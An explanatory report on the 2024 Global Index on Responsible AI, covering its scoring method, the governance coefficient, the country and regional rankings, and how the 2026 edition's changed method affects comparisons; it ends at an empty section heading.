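# The Global Index on Responsible AI 2024: main findings and country rankings

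## What the index measured and how a country's score was calculated

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks countries by what their governments, universities, civil society groups and companies are doing to make artificial intelligence respect human rights. The first edition, published in June 2024, scored 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa, from 0 to 100, and the Netherlands came first. The best-known earlier international rankings of AI measured other things. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026), the methodology of the second edition, compares the index with two of them. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index measures national AI capacity, and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index rates how ready governments are to use AI in the public sector, so a country can do well on both without protecting people from faulty algorithms.

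### Origin and funding

The Global Center on AI Governance, a research hub in Cape Town, publishes the index. Rachel Adams leads the Center and is the first author of the 2024 report. The Center announced its opening on 16 May 2024, shortly before the index came out, in Global Center on AI Governance's *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024). The project already existed in 2022, when the Paris Peace Forum, a French initiative on global governance, gave it an award, according to the Forum's *The largest study on responsible AI is out* (2024).

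Most of the index's funding came from Canada. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges grants from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public funder of research in developing countries, and USAID, the American aid agency. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* also lists Global Affairs Canada as a funder and mentions French support through the Paris Peace Forum.

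The index was launched in Washington on 13 June 2024, according to BMZ's *Launch of the Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), a notice from the German development ministry. BIRN, a network of Balkan investigative reporters that worked on the index, says the launch took place at the closing panel of a USAID forum on digital development. The press release, Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), followed on 19 June. Both dates are in use as the publication date, and both are correct.

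### Responsible AI, in 19 areas and three kinds of evidence

Adams and colleagues define responsible AI as the design, development, deployment and governance of AI in a way that respects all human rights and upholds the principles of AI ethics at every stage of a system's life. Under this definition, everyone involved in a country's AI is responsible for its human, social and environmental effects. The principles come largely from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The first edition covers evidence from November 2021 to 1 November 2023.

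To make the definition measurable, the team split it into 19 thematic areas, on which it scored each country, and grouped these into three dimensions. Human Rights and AI includes gender equality, children's rights, bias and unfair discrimination, cultural and linguistic diversity, and data protection. Responsible AI Governance includes national AI policy; human oversight; accountability; proportionality; transparency; public procurement; access to remedy and redress; and safety, accuracy and reliability. Responsible AI Capacities includes international cooperation. The remaining five areas are labour protection, impact assessments, public participation, public sector skills and competition authorities.

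In every area researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which the report's authors call pillars.

A government framework is a national law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline, binding or not, that addresses AI in the area in question. One example, for labour protection, is Portugal's April 2023 amendment to its Labour Code, which gave union representatives access to the criteria behind algorithmic decisions about workers.

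Government actions are steps to develop or carry out a framework, or initiatives that a government runs without a framework. For example, Mexico's Ministry of Culture led research for Woolaroo, a machine-learning project to preserve endangered languages, including Mayan and Tepehua.

The third pillar covers non-state actors working in the area: universities, civil society organisations and private companies. For example, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Kenya studied gender bias in AI assistants and its possible effects on African women.

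A country's score depended partly on whether a measure fell under the first or second pillar. Adeleke and colleagues explain that the first edition counted a draft as a government action. The Philippines' House Bill No. 7913, which would guarantee people a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, therefore belonged in the second pillar, however detailed its text. Researchers could also enter only one government action per area, so a ministry with five programmes on children and AI got no more credit for the number of programmes than a ministry with one.

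### From questionnaire to score

Each country had its own researcher, who filled in a survey of 1,862 questions, 98 for each of the 19 areas. Across 138 countries, the surveys could produce up to about 257,000 answers. The questions covered facts a researcher could document, such as whether a framework existed and what kind of instrument it was.

Each questionnaire went through two rounds of review. First, the regional partner organisations that supervised the researchers approved or rejected it against common guidelines. LIRNEasia, the Sri Lankan policy institute that did this for 15 countries, describes the second round in *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). A separate group of reviewers commented on each questionnaire that passed, and the partner worked through the comments with the researcher before the final submission. This process is good at catching evidence that does not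 support an answer, but less good at finding a guideline that the researcher missed. Because each country had one researcher, the results depended a good deal on how well that person searched. Adams and colleagues concede that any index depends on the data available and carries cultural and political biases.

The answers then became a number in these steps:

1. Each country received a score for every pillar in every area, 57 scores in all, on a scale from 0 to 100.
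2. For each pillar, the team averaged the 19 area scores into one pillar score.
3. It adjusted each pillar score by a coefficient, a country-specific correction for the general quality of government and the state of civil freedoms.
4. It multiplied the three adjusted pillar scores by fixed weights and added them up.

According to Adeleke and colleagues, the first step for frameworks depended mainly on whether a framework existed and how enforceable it was. The team judged enforceability by the type of document, so a law scored higher than a guideline. What the law provided for, whom it covered and whether it had a budget had little effect on the score, and the second edition added questions on such points.

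Members of the core team set the weights by each distributing 100 points among the pillars, considering how much each pillar mattered for responsible AI and for policy, and how reliable its data were. Adeleke and colleagues report that frameworks and actions together received 80 per cent of the weight and non-state actors 20 per cent. They do not say how the 80 per cent was divided between the two government pillars, but this can be worked out from a country's published figures.

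### Georgia as a worked example

The Institute for Development of Freedom of Information (IDFI), a Georgian organisation and the index's partner for Eastern Europe and Central Asia, published Georgia's three pillar scores in *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024). Georgia scored 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. Its total score of 17.83 put it 60th.

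If non-state actors carry 20 per cent, they contribute 3.338 points. The other 14.492 must come from 28.30 and 7.93, with weights that add up to 80 per cent, and only an even split gives that result. Rounding in the published figures leaves room for less than a tenth of a percentage point either way. The formula is therefore:

Score = 0.40 × frameworks + 0.40 × actions + 0.20 × non-state actors

| Pillar | Georgia's score | Weight | Points in the total |
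|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 28.30 | 40% | 11.320 |
| Government actions | 7.93 | 40% | 3.172 |
| Non-state actors | 16.69 | 20% | 3.338 |
| Total | | | 17.830 |

Nearly two thirds of Georgia's points come from frameworks, although the country had no national AI policy. IDFI's account explains much of this. An order by the president of the National Bank on the risks of statistical, AI and machine-learning models applied only to banking and finance, but it could earn credit in six areas because it touched five of the nine governance areas as well as bias and discrimination. The other main document was the Law on Personal Data Protection, which lets people contest automated decisions but does not mention artificial intelligence by name. The framework pillar gives credit for breadth of coverage, so Georgia's 28.30 does not measure how well the law protects Georgians from AI.

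The low figure for government actions fits IDFI's remark that government initiatives were scarce. Work by universities and civil society groups contributed slightly more points than government actions, even though it was weighted half as much.

The three published scores add up to the total with no further correction, so they must already include the coefficient. Georgia's 7.93 for actions therefore combines what the researcher found with a judgement on Georgian institutions at large, and these figures alone are not enough to separate the two.

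### The coefficient

Six data series went into the correction. Four measure aspects of government and come from the World Bank:

- rule of law
- regulatory quality
- government effectiveness
- control of corruption

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, supplies the other two: freedom of expression and belief, and associational and organisational rights. Adams and colleagues list these inputs in the report and give the formula in a separate methodology. Judging by their description of the purpose, the World Bank series seem meant for the two government pillars and the Freedom House series for non-state actors.

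Suppose two countries have identical AI rules, worth 60 points before the adjustment, and the coefficient is a simple multiplier of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The first country would keep 54 points and the second 30. After weighting, their total scores would differ by 9.6 points, more than half the total that put Georgia in 60th place.

A correction like this makes sense because the survey mostly records whether documents exist, which doesn't show whether the rules in them work. A right to contest an automated decision does little good if the courts take bribes or the regulator has no staff. Without an adjustment, a government could raise its score by publishing guidelines that nobody intended to follow. Adams and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the frameworks worked, and they present the coefficient as a way to get closer to each framework's real effect.

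None of the six series concerns AI. The World Bank's methodology paper, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), describes composites of perception data from 35 sources, including household and firm surveys and expert assessments. They measure what people think of a country's government as a whole. Because the formula includes them, a country with trusted institutions scores higher than a country with distrusted ones when the AI evidence is the same, and a country's score can change between editions even if its AI policy does not. The ranking also cannot serve as independent proof that well-governed countries handle AI better, since that result is partly built into the formula.

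The correction also overlaps with the second pillar. Adams and colleagues already use government actions as a proxy for how frameworks perform, so a state that passes rules but doesn't carry them out can lose points twice, for the missing actions and through the coefficient. The effect on non-state actors is even stranger, because a group that documents algorithmic bias under a repressive government may do braver work than a similar group in a free country but add less to its country's score.

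*Desgining a right based responsible index* (2023), an introductory essay to the index, promised to assess countries fairly, in line with the human rights principle that states realise social and economic rights progressively, as far as their resources allow. The scoring method is in tension with that aim, because the coefficient lowers the scores of countries with weak institutions, which are often short of money.

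On balance, the adjustment is easier to defend for frameworks than for the other two pillars, because the strength of courts and regulators directly affects how effective a rule is. The underlying evidence, which the Center published country by country, is a better guide to what a country has done about AI than its total score.

In the second edition, Adeleke and colleagues replaced the coefficients with a separate pillar for enabling conditions, worth 30 per cent of the score, citing easier interpretation as one reason. General conditions still affect the score, but their influence is now visible. A country with no AI evidence at all, however well run, would score zero under a multiplier but could score up to 30 points under the new formula.

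### What the scores leave out

According to Adams and colleagues, the index does not measure how far AI systems in a country meet responsible AI standards in their design or use. It also does not measure what large technology companies do in different parts of the world, or the effects of what they do. Nor does it measure the quality and performance of the frameworks, actions and initiatives that the researchers found, and it uses government actions and the coefficient as substitutes.

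Together, these exclusions are large. The index defines responsible AI in terms of systems and the people who build and run them, but it scores the documents and activities around them. A high score means that a researcher found many relevant rules and initiatives in a country whose institutions have a good reputation. A country can score high even if its police use a badly flawed face-recognition system. Companies count only as non-state actors, so a firm's ethics initiative can raise its country's score, but a harmful product does not lower it.

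The second edition narrows one of these gaps. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) lowers a country's score where there is credible evidence that its government used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, such as social scoring. The 2024 formula had no such deduction. It ranges from 4 per cent for one documented case to 10 per cent for four or more, and it affected 35 of the 135 countries in the second edition. The index still does not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies.

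## The country ranking and the low scores worldwide

The Netherlands came first in 2024 with 86.16 points out of 100, and Germany came second with 82.77. No other country scored above 75. The figures below come from the Spanish edition of the report, *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), which lists every country's total and pillar scores.

| Rank | Country | Total | Frameworks | Actions | Non-state actors |
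|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Netherlands | 86.16 | 74.33 | 95.46 | 91.23 |
| 2 | Germany | 82.77 | 72.69 | 93.00 | 82.48 |
| 3 | Ireland | 74.98 | 81.71 | 74.17 | 63.16 |
| 4 | United Kingdom | 73.12 | 60.66 | 80.90 | 82.48 |
| 5 | United States | 72.81 | 62.41 | 79.19 | 80.87 |
| 6 | Estonia | 67.61 | 65.58 | 81.52 | 43.86 |
| 7 | Italy | 61.80 | 59.99 | 55.96 | 77.10 |
| 8 | France | 57.62 | 56.23 | 58.92 | 57.81 |
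| 9 | Canada | 57.39 | 37.80 | 80.84 | 49.68 |
| 10 | Australia | 56.22 | 34.69 | 72.44 | 66.82 |

The weights worked out from Georgia's figures (40, 40 and 20 per cent) reproduce all ten totals.

### Why the Netherlands came first

The Netherlands had the highest score of all 138 countries for government actions and for non-state actors, and came second to Ireland for frameworks. It led Germany by 3.39 points overall, and slightly more than half of that lead came from non-state actors, the pillar with the smallest weight.

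The Netherlands, which ranked first overall, also had the highest scores in Responsible AI Governance (91.12) and Responsible AI Capacities (88.59). It came third in Human Rights and AI with 78.74, behind Ireland (84.11) and Germany (80.30). The whole index is built on human rights, but this dimension deals with them most directly.

In its press release, the Global Center on AI Governance attributed the Dutch result to robust governance, proactive government measures and a thriving non-state sector, an explanation that largely restates the index's three pillars.

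Digital Government's *Netherlands Takes First Place in the Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), an article on a Dutch government website, called the ranking "a source of national pride". It pointed to research labs in which companies, officials, academics and civil society groups work together, and to Dutch frameworks and impact assessments for algorithms. It also listed five of the index's ten main conclusions, but left out the first, that AI governance does not translate into responsible AI.

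Elja Daae, who coordinates policy on AI and algorithms at the Dutch interior ministry, was more careful, writing that everyone could be proud of the result but that the country still had to look at itself critically, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. Alongside the ranking, the magazine mentioned the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly labelled tens of thousands of people as fraudsters on the basis of unclear and biased models. A country could score well under the 2024 method despite such a scandal, because the formula deducted nothing for the harm, and the new rules, research and campaigning that tend to follow can earn points.

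The German development ministry (BMZ) presented Germany's second place mainly in terms of foreign aid. It reported that Germany had performed well in 17 of the 19 areas, then described FAIR Forward, its programme to promote ethical AI and the use of AI against poverty in other countries. But Germany scored lowest on Responsible AI Capacities (64.03), the dimension that includes international cooperation. The dimension score alone doesn't show whether cooperation or another area lowered it.

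### Two thirds of countries at 25 points or less

Below the top dozen, scores fall quickly. Adams and colleagues sort countries into four bands and give the population of each in a chart.

| Score | Countries | Share of countries | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75 | 2 | 1% | 101 |
| Above 50, up to 75 | 10 | 7% | 729 |
| Above 25, up to 50 | 34 | 25% | 3,751 |
| 0 to 25 | 92 | 67% | 2,505 |

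The 138 countries scored an average of 19.8. A few high scores pull the average up, so the median of 12.1 is a better guide to the typical country. Sixty-five countries scored below 10.

The low scores come largely from a lack of national rules. Fifty-three countries scored zero for government frameworks, meaning the index credited them with none in any of the 19 areas. A country with that zero can score at most 60 points. The highest scorer among the 53, Costa Rica, reached 27.05.

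The lowest scores contain almost no information about AI policy. The last six countries are Liberia, Myanmar, Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and South Sudan, with totals from 0.67 down to 0.47. All their points come from government actions in Responsible AI Capacities. Adams and colleagues report that most countries did well on international cooperation because they had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and these six probably earned their points the same way. If so, the evidence for each was similar, and their order may be due to differences in the coefficient for general quality of government.

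The regions differ widely. The averages below are unweighted, so a small country counts as much as a large one.

| Region | Countries | Average | Above 25 points | Leading country (rank, score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 3 | 48.7 | 2 | United States (5th, 72.81) |
| Europe | 32 | 38.9 | 23 | Netherlands (1st, 86.16) |
| Middle East | 9 | 22.9 | 5 | United Arab Emirates (17th, 44.66) |
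| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 19.8 | 11 | Australia (10th, 56.22) |
| South and Central America | 14 | 17.5 | 4 | Brazil (18th, 44.42) |
| Caribbean | 9 | 6.0 | 0 | Dominican Republic (50th, 23.18) |
| Africa | 41 | 5.8 | 1 | South Africa (42nd, 27.61) |

North America's average means little because it covers only the United States, Canada and Mexico, and Mexico scored 15.77. Africa's average is more reliable because it covers 41 countries. South Africa was the only African country above 25 points, and Morocco, Benin and Senegal were the only others above 20. *South Africa Tops Africa On Responsible AI Use Index* (Afadhali, 2024) gives South Africa's total as 27.16, but the pillar scores in the same article add up to 27.61, so two digits were transposed.

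The 41 African countries in the index also lower the world average considerably. Without them it would be 25.7. The first edition made a point of covering Africa, which earlier research had neglected, and a survey with fewer African countries would have reported a higher average.

Adams and colleagues qualify the regional results by pointing out that governments would probably give AI regulation a low priority where people use little AI. The index does not adjust for how much AI a country uses, so a score of 2 could describe a country whose police and banks run unregulated AI systems, or one with hardly any such systems to regulate.

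### How many people live in low-scoring countries

Adams and colleagues write that nearly 6 billion people live in countries without adequate measures to protect or promote their rights in the context of AI. They arrive at this by counting everyone in countries that scored 50 or less. Their own chart gives a larger number:

2,505 million + 3,751 million = 6,256 million

That is about 6.26 billion people, or 88 per cent of the population of the ranked countries.

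The English edition also mistakenly gives 729 million people for both of the upper bands, which makes the chart harder to check. The Spanish edition gives 101 million for the top band, which must be right because only the Netherlands and Germany are in it. However, the Spanish text still has "nearly 6 billion".

The Center announced a revised report in *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), but only to replace an inaccurate map beside an example from Palestine. The statement mentions no change to the scores or the population figure. The best figure to quote is 6.26 billion.

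The bigger problem is the word "adequate", because nothing in the formula makes 50 the point at which protection becomes adequate. Sixty per cent of these people live in countries that scored between 25 and 50, among them China and India. Slovenia (49.58) falls just below 50 and Japan (52.21) just above it. Yet Slovenia scored far higher than Japan for frameworks (68.89 against 28.86), the written rules that are the closest thing in the index to legal protection. The scores show only that about 6.26 billion people live in countries that scored 50 or less.

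### How much weight a rank can bear

Small differences in rank mean very little. Full marks for a framework in one thematic area add at most 2.1 points to a country's total (100 ÷ 19 × 0.40). Greece, Lithuania and Austria, in 28th to 30th place, are within 0.10 points of one another. If Lithuania's researcher had missed one top-scoring law, the country could have dropped from 29th to 34th.

Further down the ranking, even smaller differences in score can change a country's place. The 38 countries from 101st to 138th are within three points of each other. Burkina Faso's framework score contributed one point to its total, and without that point the country would have ranked 119th instead of 107th. But Germany was nearly eight points ahead of Ireland, so no single piece of evidence could have moved the Netherlands or Germany out of the top two, though their order is less certain.

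A country's rank also depends on which other countries are included. Adams and colleagues chose countries where they could recruit qualified researchers and already had partners; governments had no say. The survey left out Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Israel and Russia, so the Netherlands ranked first without being compared with several plausible rivals.

The index's evidence stops on 1 November 2023, so no EU member could earn framework credit in the first edition for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Council of the EU gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, about three weeks before the launch of the index. The Act's first measures came into effect in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

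The 21 EU members in the ranking ranged from 1st place to 49th (Croatia, with a score of 23.58), so national measures explain most of the difference between them. A law that applies in every member state could narrow that range and lift EU countries relative to the United Kingdom. The American result is also out of date, because an executive order rescinded earlier AI directives in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

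Adams and colleagues planned to publish new results in early 2025 and every year after that. The second edition came out in July 2026, when the newest evidence used for the 2024 ranking was 32 months old.

Other indices rank countries differently, mostly because they measure different things. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on Stanford University's ranking of national AI activity, covers 36 countries with 42 indicators. For 2023 it puts the United States first by a wide margin, followed by China and the United Kingdom. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, the United States came 5th, China 32nd and the United Kingdom 4th. China is the clearest example of a leading AI power with a low score for responsible AI, at 35.30.

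Disagreement between two indices of values is more awkward, because they measure more similar things. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) assesses the policies and practices of 80 countries. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom rank highest. The Dutch and British results agree well with the responsible AI ranking, but Canada was only 9th there, Japan 12th and South Korea 27th. Some of the difference may be due to the later evidence. The rest is presumably due to what each team chose to count, and we can't tell from the rankings which choice is better.

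Summaries of the index can overstate what it measures. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), a side-by-side comparison, describes the index's subject as "Responsible AI implementation", although the index does not assess AI systems themselves.

### Why the 2026 scores are not a sequel

In the second edition, Norway came first and the Netherlands dropped to fifth. Nigeria replaced South Africa as the highest-ranked African country. The 2024 averages in this table are calculated from the ranking.

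| | First edition (2024) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | not included | 1st, 74.66 |
| Netherlands | 1st, 86.16 | 5th, 69.58 |
| Nigeria | 80th, 7.21 | 38th, 45.93 |
| World average | 19.8 | about 35 |
| African average | 5.8 | 21.79 |

Comparing the 2024 and 2026 results directly may be misleading. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* reports that Nigeria climbed 42 places in two years, and quotes the minister, Bosun Tijani, calling the result a testament to Nigeria's deliberate efforts. The same comparison would show Jordan falling from 38th to 49th, the rank reported in Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*. The Netherlands would have lost more than 16 points while the world gained 15, and the top band of 2024 would now be empty, since no country reached 75 in 2026.

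Changes of method could produce much of this without any change in the countries. The most important change replaced the coefficient with a pillar for enabling conditions, which counts for 30 per cent of the score. If a country scored 10 points for its AI evidence and 40 for its enabling conditions, the old method with a coefficient of 0.5 would have given it 5. The new method, in simplified form, gives it 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 40 = 19. The switch makes little difference for a country with excellent evidence and trusted institutions, because the coefficient reduced its score only slightly.

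This helps explain why low scores rose so much, and the African average fits the pattern. Africa gained about 16 points and the world about 15, so the gap hardly changed. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reports that Africa is still the lowest-scoring region, but that several of its countries are carrying out reforms. The averages alone can't show how much of the gain came from reforms and how much from the new formula.

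Other changes push scores down. The team has added questions about the content of frameworks, so a strategy with little substance should score lower than before. The team has also regrouped the subjects into five new dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and AI in public services. A country that did well on the old list may do worse on the new one.

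The new deduction for harmful government uses of AI can explain only part of the Dutch decline. Even if the Netherlands had received the maximum deduction of 10 per cent, its score without it would have been about 77, well below its earlier 86.16. The country also fell four places, but not all four countries overtook it, because at least one of them, Norway, was not in the first ranking.

Some of Nigeria's 42-place rise surely reflects new policy. TechCabal lists measures that the second edition credits, including a national AI strategy and a 2025 directive with safeguards for children's data. But the list also includes the Nigeria Data Protection Act, which became law in June 2023, within the first edition's evidence period. The rise therefore also reflects the new scoring method, and a proper comparison would require scoring both sets of evidence by the same formula.

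Counts of what countries have adopted show change better than ranks do. According to TechCabal, countries in the Global South have increased the number of responsible AI topics covered by their national frameworks by 83 per cent since the first edition, compared with 35 per cent in developed economies. The Global South countries started from a much lower base, which makes a large percentage increase easier to reach, and most of their frameworks are not binding. The second edition's press release, reproduced in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, describes a widening gap between countries that turn their commitments into enforceable rules and those that still rely mainly on principles and strategies. Poorer countries may be catching up in the number of topics their frameworks cover while falling further behind in enforceable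 rules.

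## AI strategies compared with actual protections

The first of the index's ten main conclusions is that AI governance does not translate into responsible AI. Whether that is true depends on what "governance" means. It can mean a strategy, a binding rule, a step to implement either, or a protection people can use, and a country may have one without the others.

### From strategy to protection

A strategy sets out what a government intends to do about AI. A binding rule obliges someone to act, usually under threat of a penalty. Governments can carry out a strategy or rule by, for example, setting up an oversight body, funding a programme or rewriting officials' forms. A protection lets people respond when an AI system treats them badly, for example by demanding that a human review the decision.

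| | Example | How the 2024 index treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Brazil's AI strategy calls for assessments of AI's effects on safety, human rights and the environment | Government framework |
| Binding rule | Greece's Law 4961/2022 makes employers assess the impact of AI on their staff, and the labour inspectorate can impose sanctions | Government framework, with a higher score |
| Step to carry it out | Chile's standard tender documents ask suppliers of algorithms to analyse them for bias | Government action |
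| Usable protection | Croatia's 2022 labour law amendment gives platform workers rights to human involvement in automated decisions | No separate measure |

The index's framework pillar combines strategies and laws, which the World Bank separates into soft law and hard law. The World Bank describes soft law as adaptable but mostly concerned with general principles, and hard law as setting clear rules that authorities can enforce.

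The 2024 scores reflect the difference between a recommendation and a legal requirement, but the report's counts of countries with frameworks do not. A country whose strategy recommends impact assessments counts the same as one whose law requires them.

### What the 2024 evidence shows

Adams and colleagues argue that in most surveyed countries, the national AI strategy is the main or only government framework on AI. Most strategies are not enforceable, and few include a broad range of responsible AI principles. They conclude that AI governance "remains an idea rather than a concrete approach". The Global Center on AI Governance called it "more theoretical than practical" in its press release.

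The claim about most countries can't be literally true, because only 54 of the 138 countries (39 per cent) had a strategy. It could be true of the 85 countries that scored above zero for frameworks.

The table below compares strategies with frameworks on specific subjects. The figures for bias, children's rights and cultural diversity come from a chart in the Spanish edition, as do some of the figures for government actions. A dash means the report gives no separate count of government actions.

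| Subject | Countries with a framework | Share of 138 | Countries with a government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 54 | 39% | – |
| Impact assessments | 43 | 31% | – |
| Bias and unfair discrimination | 40 | 29% | 41 |
| Access to remedy and redress | 35 | 25% | – |
| Safety, accuracy and reliability | 34 | 25% | 38 |
| Labour protection | 33 | 24% | 39 |
| Children's rights | 30 | 22% | 36 |
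| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 26 | 19% | 31 |
| Gender equality | 24 | 17% | 37 |
| Public procurement | 24 | 17% | – |

Labour protection is the only subject for which the report separates laws from other frameworks. Of the 33 labour frameworks, 7 were enforceable laws and 26 were strategies, policies and guidelines, so about 5 per cent of the countries surveyed had an enforceable law. Half of the European countries and five of the nine in the Middle East had some kind of labour framework, compared with four of the 41 in Africa.

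The same caution applies to safety. Adams and colleagues write that 34 countries had frameworks to enforce technical standards, and IDFI calls these documents binding. But the count includes any kind of framework, and both of the report's main examples are non-binding: a set of ethics principles and guidelines in the United Arab Emirates and a roadmap for AI standards in Ireland.

In all six areas with counts of both frameworks and actions, more governments had taken an action than had a framework. This is evidence against the view that governments write documents and then do nothing. For gender equality, at least 13 governments had acted without a framework. Some of these actions may have been modest, though, because the first edition counted draft laws as actions.

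Thirty-six per cent of countries, or about 50, had a framework on AI safety, a government action on it, or both. Since 34 had a framework and 38 had an action, about 22 must have had both. About 12 therefore had a framework but no recorded action, and about 16 had acted without a framework.

### Do countries with strategies do worse?

Adams and colleagues emphasise the 34 countries that scored above 25 and up to 50. Of these, 27 (79 per cent) had a national AI strategy, yet according to the report they were far from showing adequate capacity to ensure responsible AI.

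This shows that a strategy is not enough for a high score, but it doesn't show that strategies are useless, because they were much rarer among the lowest scorers. The 104 countries outside the middle band had 27 strategies between them. Even if none of the 12 countries scoring above 50 had one, at most 27 of the 92 countries below the middle band did, or 29 per cent. Countries in the middle band were therefore more than twice as likely to have a strategy as those below them.

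Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because a strategy itself earns points. The rest could arise because strategies lead to other measures, or because governments with more money and staff produce both. One survey of a two-year period can't distinguish between these explanations, and a strategy published in 2023 had little time to lead to other measures before the period covered by the evidence ended that November.

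The report's recommendations don't fit its diagnosis well. It advises countries scoring above 75 to adopt specific, legally enforceable frameworks on AI and human rights, but only the Netherlands and Germany scored that high. For countries scoring between 25 and 50, where the report identifies unenforceable strategies as the problem, it recommends labour frameworks and technical safety standards without saying that they should be binding. It does advise countries in the lowest band to pass or update data protection laws.

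### Why international cooperation scored highest

International cooperation was the highest-scoring thematic area in every region. Most countries did well because they could cite their adoption of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and their commitment to support the tools for implementing it. Some could also cite the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that had 29 members at the time, or regional agreements such as Latin America's Santiago Declaration.

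UNESCO's recommendation was easy evidence to find because member states had adopted it together just as the index's evidence period began. It is not binding, so a government could earn credit without passing a law or setting up an office at home. IDFI says that all 138 countries in the index have adhered to it, but this slightly overstates the number, since the ranking includes Taiwan and Kosovo, which are not UNESCO members.

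The six lowest-ranked countries and eleven others, including Chad, Togo and Sierra Leone, earned all their points in Responsible AI Capacities, the dimension that includes international cooperation. Credit for adopting the recommendation could account for the entire score of a country near the bottom, but it makes almost no difference to Germany's total.

Adams and colleagues call UNESCO's work the main mechanism for building national capacity in responsible AI, and they see the high scores as a foundation for global cooperation. Palestine's work gives this view some support, since it drafted a regional code of AI ethics, based on the recommendation, as a baseline for Arab countries. But adopting the recommendation shows that a government agreed to a text, and is weak evidence that the government can inspect an algorithm or compensate someone it harmed.

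### Japan and Slovenia

Japan and Slovenia reached similar totals by opposite routes. Japan scored low for frameworks and high for actions, and Slovenia did the reverse.

| | Japan | Slovenia | Effect on the difference in totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 28.86 | 68.89 | Slovenia +16.01 |
| Government actions | 72.54 | 39.63 | Japan +13.16 |
| Non-state actors | 58.25 | 30.84 | Japan +5.48 |
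| Total | 52.21 | 49.58 | Japan +2.63 |

On the two government pillars together, Slovenia was 2.85 points ahead. Japan finished higher only because of its universities, civil society groups and companies.

Adams and colleagues cite the two countries as evidence that there are many pathways to responsible AI. The similar totals can't establish that, because they depend on giving frameworks and actions the same weight. If frameworks had counted for 50 per cent and actions for 30, Slovenia would have led by about 4.7 points.

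The two pillars also benefit people in different ways. A government programme can improve many AI systems before they harm anyone, but it may end when its budget runs out, and people usually can't go to court to demand its benefits. A law can give them that right, but probably only some of Slovenia's framework points come from laws. One document the report credits is a national AI programme up to 2025, which promotes the development of AI in Slovene.

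Costa Rica is a more extreme case than Japan. Like South Sudan, it had no framework credit, yet its score for government actions (58.29) was almost the same as France's (58.92).

### How well the argument holds up

The biggest complication in comparing AI strategies with actual protections is that general laws can also protect people from harm by AI. Someone rejected for a job by a biased system may be able to sue under an ordinary discrimination law that never mentions AI. Similarly, Georgia's data protection law gives people the right to contest automated decisions.

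It is unclear how consistently the index credited such laws. Georgia's law counted under data protection, but its right to contest a decision apparently earned no credit under redress. Redress is one of the governance areas, and IDFI names the National Bank's order as the only document that addressed any of them. If researchers in other countries did credit such rights as redress, the count of 35 countries with redress frameworks mixes different standards.

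General law also has limits. IDFI points out that the Georgian law does not cover repairing damage caused by an AI system, so someone may get a decision reversed and still bear the loss. *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, a paper from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, says that existing regulations should in theory cover AI at work but may have gaps, and that labour inspectors may lack the knowledge or staff to deal with new risks. The counts therefore understate legal protection, though by less than a list of general laws would suggest.

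The report's choice of which areas to give counts for also sharpens the contrast between strategies and protections. A chart of the 19 areas, apparently ordered by score, has international cooperation at the top and competition authorities at the bottom. Apart from strategies, the report gives framework counts only for the nine areas ranked 10th to 18th. It gives none for the seven areas just above them, which include data protection, accountability, transparency and human oversight. Data protection ranked near the top, and it is the area in which people are most likely to have rights they can already use. Counts for all 19 areas would probably show a smaller gap between strategies and protections.

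Adams and colleagues concede that governments have less reason to act where people use little AI, but this argument is becoming weaker as the technology spreads. By the second edition, 53 per cent of the world's population had used generative AI tools, according to the press release reproduced by the EU-Africa Chamber. Stanford HAI reports that national AI strategies are now spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago.

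Many of the frameworks that look like protections in the table are themselves strategies. Brazil's strategy is the report's main example for impact assessments, and Chile's national AI policy is its example for procurement. If laws were as rare among the 35 redress frameworks as among labour frameworks, only about seven would be binding. Even a binding rule protects people only when someone uses it or an authority enforces it. The 2024 counts don't include complaints, inspections or compensation payments, so they can't show how many people any of these frameworks helped.

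For most of the specific risks the report covered, frameworks were less common than AI strategies in 2023, and few of the labour protection frameworks were laws. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion rather than the headline. The first edition left the question of how often governments carried out their strategies and frameworks to the second.

### Implementation and binding force in the second edition

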